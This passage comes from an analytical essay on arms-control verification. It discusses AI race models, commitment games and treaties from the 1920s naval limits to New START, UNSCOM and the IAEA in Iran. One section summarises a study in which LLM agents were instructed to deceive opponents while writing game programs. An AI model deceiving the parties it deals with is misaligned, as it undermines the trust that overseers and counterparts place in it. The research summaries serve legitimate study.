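Its practical lesson is that openness helps early in a technology's life, when nobody knows what works and decisiveness is low. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work accurately, and the race became more dangerous. If AI follows this path, checks that reveal each side's progress would be safest early on and most hazardous near the end, when governments would probably want them most.

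### What the racers learn, and what they don't

In both models, the information that raises risk is about capability. Neither model lets a racer observe its rival's precautions, which an agreement on safety would have to verify. Verifying them might also reveal who is ahead, but only as a side effect. A check that confirmed each side's precautions without revealing its progress would leave the rivals in the private case, while a check that revealed both could push two close rivals into the public case.

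The zeros in the "no information" column require teams that don't know even their own capability, so secrecy can't produce them. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were that uninformed in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. A company that measures its own systems every month is in the private case at best. Both models also assume that either all teams see their rivals' capability or none do, so they don't cover a spy who works for only one side. In both models, the teams choose their safety levels once and make no promises to each other.

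That last assumption matters most. Suppose two teams with capabilities 1.9 and 1.8 and enmity of 0.5 know everything about each other. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 0.8 and the teams' expected payoffs are 0.2 and 0.1. If a binding agreement held both to complete safety, the leader would still win and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5, so both would sign. At an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing either way and has no reason to sign. Even a binding agreement therefore depends on the laggard preferring a safe loss to a disaster.

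### Revealing oneself only to a rival who is bound

Binding promises can also govern disclosure. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) starts with an example of two countries on the brink of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and Country 1 doesn't know which. Country 1 would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't target the weak point without knowing where it is. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also learn the location.

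Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and Country 1 believes there is a 20 percent chance that Country 2 is strong. A strong Country 2 expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.2. If Country 1 offers 0.6, Country 2 accepts either way and Country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when Country 2 is weak and expects 0.2 from war when Country 2 is strong, which averages 0.68. So Country 1 offers 0.2, and a strong Country 2 fights.

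Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But Country 1 would then offer it just 0.6, no better than it would get from war, and would know where to strike. A strong Country 2 therefore refuses inspections and the two countries go to war, although peace would leave them better off by a combined 0.2.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy, each country submits a commitment device that can depend on the other's. Country 2's device might admit inspectors and accept 0.7, provided that Country 1's device commits it to making that offer and not exploiting the weak point. If Country 1 submits anything else, Country 2 reveals nothing and fights. Country 1 is therefore already committed when it learns the weak point. Under this agreement, Country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2 from a strong opponent, and Country 2 gets 0.7 instead of 0.6.

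Devices that make both a player's action and its disclosure conditional can provably support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome in which no player would do better by refusing. The result depends on both kinds of conditioning. In earlier work, devices disclosed information unconditionally, so the punishing player had already exposed itself and fewer outcomes were possible.

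### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can serve as commitment devices. In a program game, each player submits a program that plays on its behalf and can read the other player's program first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the players can achieve mutual cooperation if each submits the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Neither player gains by submitting something else. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that an unconditional promise to cooperate would fail because the rival could exploit it.

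Tennenholtz's program is brittle because it treats a rival that behaves identically as an enemy if the rival's code has one extra space. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The small probability stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. With payoffs of 5 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a program that always defects earns 1 + 4ε against it. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.2, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

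DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this idea to players with private information. Their program discloses that information and plays its agreed part if the other programs do the same. A cheat can still profit from the unconditional cooperation, but by at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game when ε is 0.01.

Conditional disclosure faces severe practical obstacles. A player has to show that the code it reveals governs its behavior, and the code may itself contain the secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would inspect each other and report only the agreed outputs. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have the transparency and power to commit that this requires.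 A government also can't turn its cabinet's decision-making into a program for a rival to inspect. Conditional disclosure therefore shows what verification could achieve if both sides could bind themselves at once, which rivals are far from able to do now.

### Experiments with visible strategies

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, in which the three best entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass instead uses nine strategies written in plain English, pairing each with all nine, including itself, for 81 pairings. In each pairing, an AI model read both texts and decided whether the first player would split 60 units equally or keep them all. The strategy that shared only with those who would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last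 at 40.4. Two other AI models judged the same pairings, and each agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions.

Several features of the design favor this result. Most of the nine strategies punish takers, and the AI judge applies each text faithfully, so nobody can write one thing and do another. Glass also gives each extra unit less value than the one before, which makes one share received worth about five shares given. If units had constant value, a share received would only offset a share given.

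Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let AI agents write the programs themselves. Each agent had instructions to cooperate while maximizing its score, to deceive where useful, or simply to maximize its score. In each of ten rounds, agents could study their opponent's previous program and write a new one. Each pairing played ten of these ten-round matches. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate which type would spread through a population. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain maximizers took over from any starting mix.

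The programs relied on reading code mainly in the first round, then reacted more to what the opponent did. Cooperation in a repeated game doesn't require readable code, so the stable cooperators are weak evidence that transparency helps cooperation. The agents also needed to read code accurately. In a separate test on 239 programs with scrambled names, the best model correctly predicted in 84 percent of cases whether a program would keep cooperating. Newer models would probably do better, but the programs would also be harder to read.

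People also behave conditionally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a race of at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player one step. Unsafe development moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it carried a growing chance of a personal setback, capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, players were no more careful with a 90 percent cap than with a 60 percent cap, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

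Players whose rival had just played unsafe had roughly 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe next. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings came from exploring the data after the registered tests had failed, so they need replication.

None of these three experiments compared visible rivals with hidden ones, and the human players risked only a setback to themselves, not a shared disaster. The results are still relevant to the race models, because players who saw a rival play unsafely tended to copy it, and those who saw a rival play safely were more likely to switch to safe play themselves.

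## Arms-control agreements from the 1920s to 2026 and how they were checked

The main negotiations since the First World War fit Coe and Vaynman's conditions for a deal fairly well, though some fit less closely than they appear to.

| Talks | What rivals could see without inspectors | Inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 and 1930 | Enough | None | Limits that held until the mid-1930s |
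| Land and air forces, 1920s and 1930s | Too little | France wanted them, Britain refused | No agreement |
| All nuclear tests, 1963 | Most tests, but not small ones underground | Three a year offered, seven asked | A ban that left out underground tests |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Too little | The Soviet Union refused | No agreement |
| Long-range missiles (SALT I), 1972 | Enough | None | Limits on launchers |
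| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–89 | Too little | Too revealing | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Too little | Almost unlimited access proposed | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | Too little | Limited access agreed | A ban |
| Long-range nuclear weapons (New START), 2010 | Launchers, but not the warheads on each missile | 18 a year for each side | Limits until 2026 |

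### Warships, armies and aircraft

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the great naval powers, and the London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Neither provided for inspections. British admirals saw no need for them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers watched the shipyards. The Admiralty accepted that a rival could slightly exceed the agreed tonnage unnoticed, but thought a small excess would hardly matter.

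Armies and air forces were harder to check. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could soon make bombers. Only inspectors could tell whether a government was preparing to do either. The Allies had imposed inspections on Germany after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that they had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement.

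Britain refused inspections. Its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had also promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines. Britain was hiding weakness, so its refusal is little evidence of whether it would have kept to the limits.

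The naval treaties reduced spending on large warships for over a decade, while other kinds of arming continued. Japan and Germany then abandoned them after political changes at home. Battleships were no easier to hide in 1936 than in 1922, but the signatories' preferences had changed, and good monitoring could not prevent that.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests stalled over the number of on-site inspections. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air or under water, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. It had once asked for about 20 visits a year and came down to seven. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspection as a cover for spying, offered three. In August 1963 the two countries instead signed a treaty that banned tests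 everywhere except underground and needed no inspectors. Both went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

Whether three visits were too few depends on how many tremors looked suspicious and how badly the Soviet Union wanted to cheat, and nobody knew either for certain. Suppose 50 tremors a year look suspicious, a cheat hides five tests among them, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits then have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55 percent chance. If only 20 tremors look suspicious, the chances are 60 and 92 percent. In the earlier illustration, a 50 percent chance of detection deterred a mildly tempted party, while a strongly tempted one required 75 percent. So three visits could be enough to deter a mildly tempted party if 20 tremors look suspicious, and seven could be too few to deter a strongly tempted one if 50 do.

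In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that "adequate" verification is a political choice. Experts can estimate the chance of detecting cheating, but someone still has to decide what chance is good enough, and that depends on how they weigh the danger of cheating against the danger of having no agreement. Someone who opposes any agreement can also insist on a standard that the other side is sure to reject.

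Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics makes verification difficult only because of the transparency–security trade-off. If inspections leaked no sensitive information, a government could accept enough of them to satisfy the other side's hawks. That seems right about hawks who want to know whether the rival is complying, but hawks who would rather compete can always ask for more, so they may respond to better verification by raising their standard.

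### From the failed Freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused the American demand for inspectors at missile bases and space-launch sites, and the talks failed. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, limited missile launchers without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman think better satellites made the difference. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the Soviet Union then used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program, which made them hard to tell apart. By the early 1970s its missiles were in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence had no difficulty distinguishing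 them.

The balance of forces may also explain why the two countries reached a deal in 1972 but not in 1964. In 1964 the United States had far more long-range missiles, so a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union in second place. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Vaynman and Volpe agree that this made a deal more attractive, but say it doesn't explain why the talks of the 1960s ran into trouble over information. Satellites, silos and the balance of forces all changed in those eight years, so comparing the two negotiations can't show how much each contributed.

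Limits on weapons in space became harder to verify as spacecraft became more versatile. In 1967 the superpowers and other countries agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The agreement had no provision for verification because American officials were confident that they could spot a violation. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to define, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on these weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian uses of space.

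This is better evidence than the pair of missile talks, because in the last of those rounds the same two governments were also agreeing to strict inspections of other weapons. Bad relations alone can't explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed. But the United States was working on space-based missile defenses, which gave it another reason to avoid a ban.

### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

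The missiles covered by the talks on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) were small and traveled on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites couldn't keep track of them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. The Soviet Union saw this as a way for the United States to learn the strengths and weaknesses of other Soviet weapons. American officials eventually realized they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American stealth technology, radar and factories. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

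In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for access to a single production plant. They devised a sensor for its gate that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. In the 1987 treaty they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and inspectors verified the destruction. The inspections were to end after a fixed period, which limited what each side could learn about the other's bases. Both would then rely on their own intelligence.

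The arrangement that succeeded would have detected less than the one that failed, but it succeeded because it also leaked much less information. This matches the model's prediction that rivals often need less revealing monitoring more than they need more powerful monitoring.

But the Soviet leadership had also changed when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. His Politburo concluded that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new judgment about how much sensitive information inspections would reveal. It could equally be the judgment of leaders who had already decided they wanted a deal. If so, their desire for restraint was at least as important in making inspections acceptable as the inspections were in making restraint possible.

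Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. It had detected the missile without inspectors, but detection didn't bring Russia back into compliance.

### How widely the pattern holds

Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of 24 technologies, described earlier, extends the test beyond the famous treaties. It covers 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time.

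| Military use | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to recognize** | 2 episodes, both with agreements | 16 episodes, many with agreements that relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to recognize** | 6 episodes, three without agreements | 5 episodes, with one agreement that had serious verification problems |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the bottom right cell. For agreements in the top right cell, governments often avoided inspections, as with warships, or limited them. Inspectors under the Korean armistice could count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could look.

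A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. Inspectors learn little about the country's other military forces from these visits. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognized that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. This is the clearest case in this section of a party that wanted restraint benefiting from inspection.

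The grades are debatable. Vaynman and Volpe count aircraft among the technologies whose military uses are easy to recognize, but British officials in 1921 complained of the "narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Warplanes and airliners have since grown less alike, and a single grade for aircraft doesn't reflect that change.

Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to belong in the bottom right cell, since its military uses look like its civilian ones and it will spread through both armies and economies. They suggest that governments limit how others use such technologies instead of who may have them. The drawback is that violations are discovered only after they have done damage.

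### New START

Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, inspectors could check things that satellites could not. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At ten of these, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but had to leave the number visible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* adds that each warhead needed its own cover.

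An earlier treaty, START I, had been more intrusive. It allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, though some New START inspections covered what had taken two under START I. START I also let each side monitor the other's assembly plants for mobile missiles, where large vehicles had to leave through one gate fitted with scales and other instruments. The Congressional Research Service quotes an American inspector at the Russian plant in Votkinsk who found the work "very monotonous", and months could pass without a missile to inspect. New START replaced the gate with 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant. The United States could accept this partly because 15 years of monitoring had given it confidence in its count of Russia's mobile missiles, so checking under one treaty reduced the access that the next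 one required.

The Arms Control Association reported that by February 2018 the United States and Russia had carried out 252 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, roughly six a day, about the location and movement of their weapons. Each country was allowed 18 inspections a year, or 252 for both over seven years, so both seem to have used every one. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* confirms that each made all 18 in 2011. Russia's declared warheads fell from 1,796 in a count published in January 2017 to 1,444 in February 2018, when the limits took effect.

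Inspections under New START ended because of the war in Ukraine, not because of anything the inspectors had found. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, saying that American travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors out while American inspectors could still enter Russia. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data, though it promised to keep to the limits. The United States withheld its own data in response.

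The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) illustrates the loss. The department was highly confident that Russia had made no large breach in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Without declarations or the chance to open missiles, it couldn't tell. It called this "a serious compliance concern", but said it had not determined that Russia's noncompliance threatened American security. In 1932, the British Admiralty had not been concerned about possible small excesses. Gallagher's argument would lead one to expect this difference.

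In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. The United States didn't reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### Governments that sign for advantage

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) complicates the division between parties seeking restraint and parties seeking advantage. It traces the aims of arms control to different beliefs about the causes of war. People who blame arms industries and militarism want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward a first strike want stability, a balance in which nobody gains by attacking. Those who blame aggressive states want a military advantage over them. Governments have usually pursued several of these aims at once. At the Washington naval conference, Britain and the United States held Japan to six tons of large warships for every ten of their own.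 Germany and Japan sought advantage both within the limits of the naval agreements and by cheating.

Britain and the United States therefore sought both restraint and advantage in the same treaty, and easy monitoring helped them get both. A government spends less to keep a lead that rivals have agreed not to challenge than to keep one it must defend by building more ships.

One answer is to ask what a government would choose without the deal. A state that prefers a lopsided limit to an arms race still gains from being able to check it, and so does its weaker partner, or it wouldn't have signed. In Coe and Vaynman's game, whether a deal is possible doesn't depend on how the two sides divide the savings. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, likewise urge the United States to consider deals with unequal terms.

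This saves the claim in a narrower form, that verification favors agreement on whatever terms the parties' relative strength allows. A party that accepts poor terms because it is weak may want to overturn them when it is stronger, as Japan did.

### Rivals that want different things

David Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, doubts that much agreement is possible. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while Russia and China want to replace it. Because their arms serve that aim, he says, the two countries have no interest in limiting them for the sake of stability. He adds that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses in order to hold back American technology, then carried out its greatest build-up of large offensive missiles and cheated repeatedly. He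 favors talking to Moscow and Beijing but not negotiating with them.

Egel and Vaynman had answered several of these points four years earlier. The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk and encrypted missile-test data that it should have shared. Neither violation ended the treaty it broke, and the superpowers negotiated the INF treaty while both remained unresolved. They argue that states don't need to trust each other as long as each believes the other sees some benefit in a deal. They cite the INF treaty as an agreement reached amid tension, but this is only partly right, since the talks that succeeded came after relations had begun to improve.

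The 1972 build-up is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the missile-defense treaty did not limit offensive missiles of the kind Trachtenberg describes. The Soviet Union moved its effort to weapons the treaty didn't cover, much as the naval powers kept spending on other arms after 1922. Two states with different aims can still both prefer a particular limit to none.

His argument is harder to rebut where a state thinks it will gain by continuing to build. China refused an American invitation to join arms talks in 2020, and Vaynman and Volpe think it may not consider limits until it catches up with the United States, which better inspections wouldn't change. The evidence on Russia is more mixed. In 2020 President Putin was willing to accept a one-year freeze on both countries' arsenals if the United States added no new verification conditions, and in 2025 he offered to keep the old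 limits without restoring inspections. Either a government that wanted restraint but feared spying or one that planned to cheat might make those offers.

### What selected cases can prove

Coe and Vaynman chose Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers because these cases differ in period, weapons and type of state. Together these arms races account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cabinet papers and intelligence reports are good evidence that governments worried about what inspectors would learn, because officials wrote them for one another, not the public.

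A single case can also disprove a sweeping claim. The INF treaty shows that hostile powers will sometimes let each other's inspectors near their missile plants, and New START shows that thorough checking is not enough to keep an agreement in force.

Cases chosen from negotiations can't show how often better verification would turn a rivalry into an agreement. A government that simply wants to win may never start talks, so it leaves no failed proposal to study. Everyone who signed a treaty preferred it, at least at the time, to the alternatives. Neither failed proposals nor signed treaties therefore provide much evidence of how verification affects a party determined to get ahead.

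Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of this problem by covering every weapons technology on their list, including those that nobody tried to limit. But they graded the technologies knowing which ones governments had limited, and some of the dates matter a great deal. In their data, long-range rockets become easy to recognize in 1970, two years before SALT I. The intelligence estimates from 1962 and 1971 support that date, but a stricter test would use graders who didn't know how the negotiations ended.

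## Iraq and Iran: inspections suspected of serving as intelligence

When the superpowers inspected each other, each could retaliate for an abuse of access by abusing its own access to the other. Iraq after 1991 and Iran in recent years had no such protection. International bodies inspected them, but some of the governments that pressed hardest for inspections also bombed the inspected countries.

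### What inspectors could demand of Iraq

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the ceasefire terms in Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, handled the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had to declare everything and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors judged necessary. The Council linked the lifting of sanctions to Iraq's disarmament and could use force if Iraq refused. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) recounts that long-term monitoring and controls on Iraq's imports and exports followed.

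Iraq hid a good deal at first. It had bought 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, and inspectors knew what had become of 487. Iraq refused to hand over the launch records that might have explained the rest, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack*. It also concealed parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological one. Coe and Vaynman note that these came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Even so, the inspectors eliminated most of Iraq's prohibited weapons capabilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*.

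The worst confrontations, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed, involved sites relevant to both the weapons search and Saddam's personal security. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were numerous and large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. They also wanted to visit the buildings and question the staff of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam.

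The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and none returned until late 2002. The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq had therefore largely given up the weapons, but it had not accounted for them and was treated as if it still had them.

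### What American intelligence took from the inspections

Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), published in the Washington Post in January, reported that the complaint was partly true. For nearly three years the United States had intermittently listened to the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly brought into Iraq. In 1996 and 1997 the inspectors carried commercial scanners, and the recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

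Time reported that Israeli intelligence had supplied the scanners after Scott Ritter, a former US Marine and leading inspector, asked for them. By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, and his colleagues thought it too dangerous for inspectors to wear eavesdropping devices, because the Iraqis would find them if they searched the inspectors.

The American government confirmed this operation, which had a legitimate purpose, since Iraq used those radios to coordinate hiding things from inspectors. But the radios also belonged to the people who protected Saddam. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials called any wider intelligence a byproduct and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow him. Confidants of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, told Gellman (1999) that Annan had convincing evidence that the intercepts had served American efforts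 to undermine the regime. The evidence that the intelligence was collected is therefore much firmer than the evidence of how Washington used it.

A second operation had no such justification. When UNSCOM changed the camera system it used to watch distant sites, American technicians hid antennas in the new equipment to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that, according to the press reports, UNSCOM didn't know about the antennas and the traffic had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and State Department declined to comment directly, but an American official told Gellman that the intelligence agencies did this because they did not want their access to Iraqi military communications to depend on a multinational body.

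Other charges are less certain. Ritter claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organized the attempt, but, as CBS News noted, he did not offer proof of everything he alleged. Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that the United States wanted the information chiefly for future bombing, but conceded that newspapers disagreed about which agencies had done what. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied. He may have been sincere about the hidden antennas, because the people who installed them reportedly kept them secret from him too.

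UNSCOM's leaders could have been honest and still have given Iraq no reliable protection against spying, because they depended on member states for equipment and for the technicians who understood it. This matters for any scheme that relies on a neutral monitor. Reports of spying wrecked what remained of the commission's standing, and the Security Council replaced it at the end of 1999.

### Why Iraq obstructed the inspections

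Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam obstructed inspections mainly because he feared for his life and his regime. The United States was trying to organize his overthrow throughout this period, and thorough inspections would have exposed how he protected himself. On captured tapes, he and his senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior U.S. officials took his refusals as proof that he had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts suggested that he might also be worried about his security.

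The older explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought for most of the 1980s, to believe he might still have the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, defends a version of this explanation using the FBI's interrogations of Saddam after his capture. Coe and Vaynman reply that Koblentz found nothing to corroborate this theory and ample evidence against it. "Nothing" seems too strong if the interrogations count as evidence at all. But the tapes deserve more weight, because they record Saddam talking to his own officials during the dispute, while the interrogations record him explaining himself afterward as a prisoner.

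Saddam may also have expected little reward for full compliance. Resolution 687 offered an end to sanctions, but the American government wanted him gone, an aim that, as MERIP noted, no other Security Council member had adopted as official policy. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that he assumed the Americans already knew the state of his programs, and that Russia and France had assured him they would block any American proposal for UN military action. If he believed all this, he had little reason to take risks to prove his innocence.

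Finally, he had real secrets to protect. He meant to restart the programs, and Iraq kept the people who could do it.

Saddam may have had all of these motives, but they have different implications for verification. Suppose someone had offered Iraq a perfect inspection, one that showed whether it had banned weapons and revealed nothing else.

| Main reason for obstruction | Effect of a perfect inspection |
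|---|---|
| Fear for the regime's security | Removes the objection |
| Wish to keep Iran guessing | Little help, because "no weapons" is the secret |
| No expectation of reward | Little help unless Washington can promise one |
| Hope of restarting the programs | Acceptable for now, unwelcome once sanctions end |

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered his security, Saddam would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and the war would not have happened. His choice of which sites to close to inspectors fits their explanation for his refusals. But avoiding war also required the United States to prefer a disarmed Saddam to a deposed one, which is doubtful after 2001, if not earlier.

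Coe and Vaynman's account of what it would have taken to satisfy Washington is better supported. American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Because Iraq was good at concealment, analysts did not expect to find much direct evidence, so its absence did not reassure them. Only near-total access could have reassured them. Coe and Vaynman argue that such access was practicable because the Iraq Survey Group achieved it at modest cost, even during an insurgency. But the group arrived behind an occupying army, after the government with the most to fear from it had fallen.

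### Iran before and after the strikes of June 2025

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent, well short of the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb. The IAEA closely monitored Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants, but the deal avoided some of the difficulties of the Iraqi inspections by providing no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman defended this gap, arguing that easy access to the bases might have helped the United States choose targets for a future attack. They cited a 2015 Washington Post article by Austin Long titled *If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal*.

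The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond its limits. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA says its inspectors last checked this stock a few days before the first Israeli strikes. On 12 June the agency's board declared that Iran was not complying with its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined later. After the ceasefire of 24 June, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency.

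Iranian officials made several separate accusations, including that the board's resolution gave the attackers a pretext. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of facilitating the strikes in this way, as Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025) reported. The dates of the resolution and the strikes are not disputed, but they can't show that Israel would have held back without the resolution.

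A more serious accusation is that the agency broke confidentiality by passing details of Iranian facilities to Israel and the United States. Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) describes the accusation but does not establish that it is true. According to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*, Iran also published files that it said it had obtained from Israel, and claimed they showed that Israel was monitoring the agency. Nobody has independently verified that claim either.

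A leak is plausible. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reported that, shortly before the war, the agency said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied the agency's confidential documents some years earlier. If Iran could get them, Israel probably could too. The agency also sends its reports on Iran to its member states, including the United States and Israel, so both learn a lot without anyone breaking a rule.

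Other facts suggest that the attackers had their own sources. The agency had never visited a new underground enrichment plant near Isfahan, which Iran first told it about that June. Inspectors were due there on the day the strikes began, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, so it could not have given that location to the attackers. The locations of the main enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, had been public for years. No public evidence shows whether inspectors' knowledge of what was inside those plants reached the attackers.

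The agency answered mainly on grounds of law and safety. Grossi said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and that inspectors had to keep working because Iran's safeguards agreement, the treaty commitment that gives them access, required it (IAEA, 2025). Britain, France, Germany and the United States commended the agency's independence, but this is unlikely to have reassured Tehran because the United States had just bombed Iran.

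### The position in late 2026

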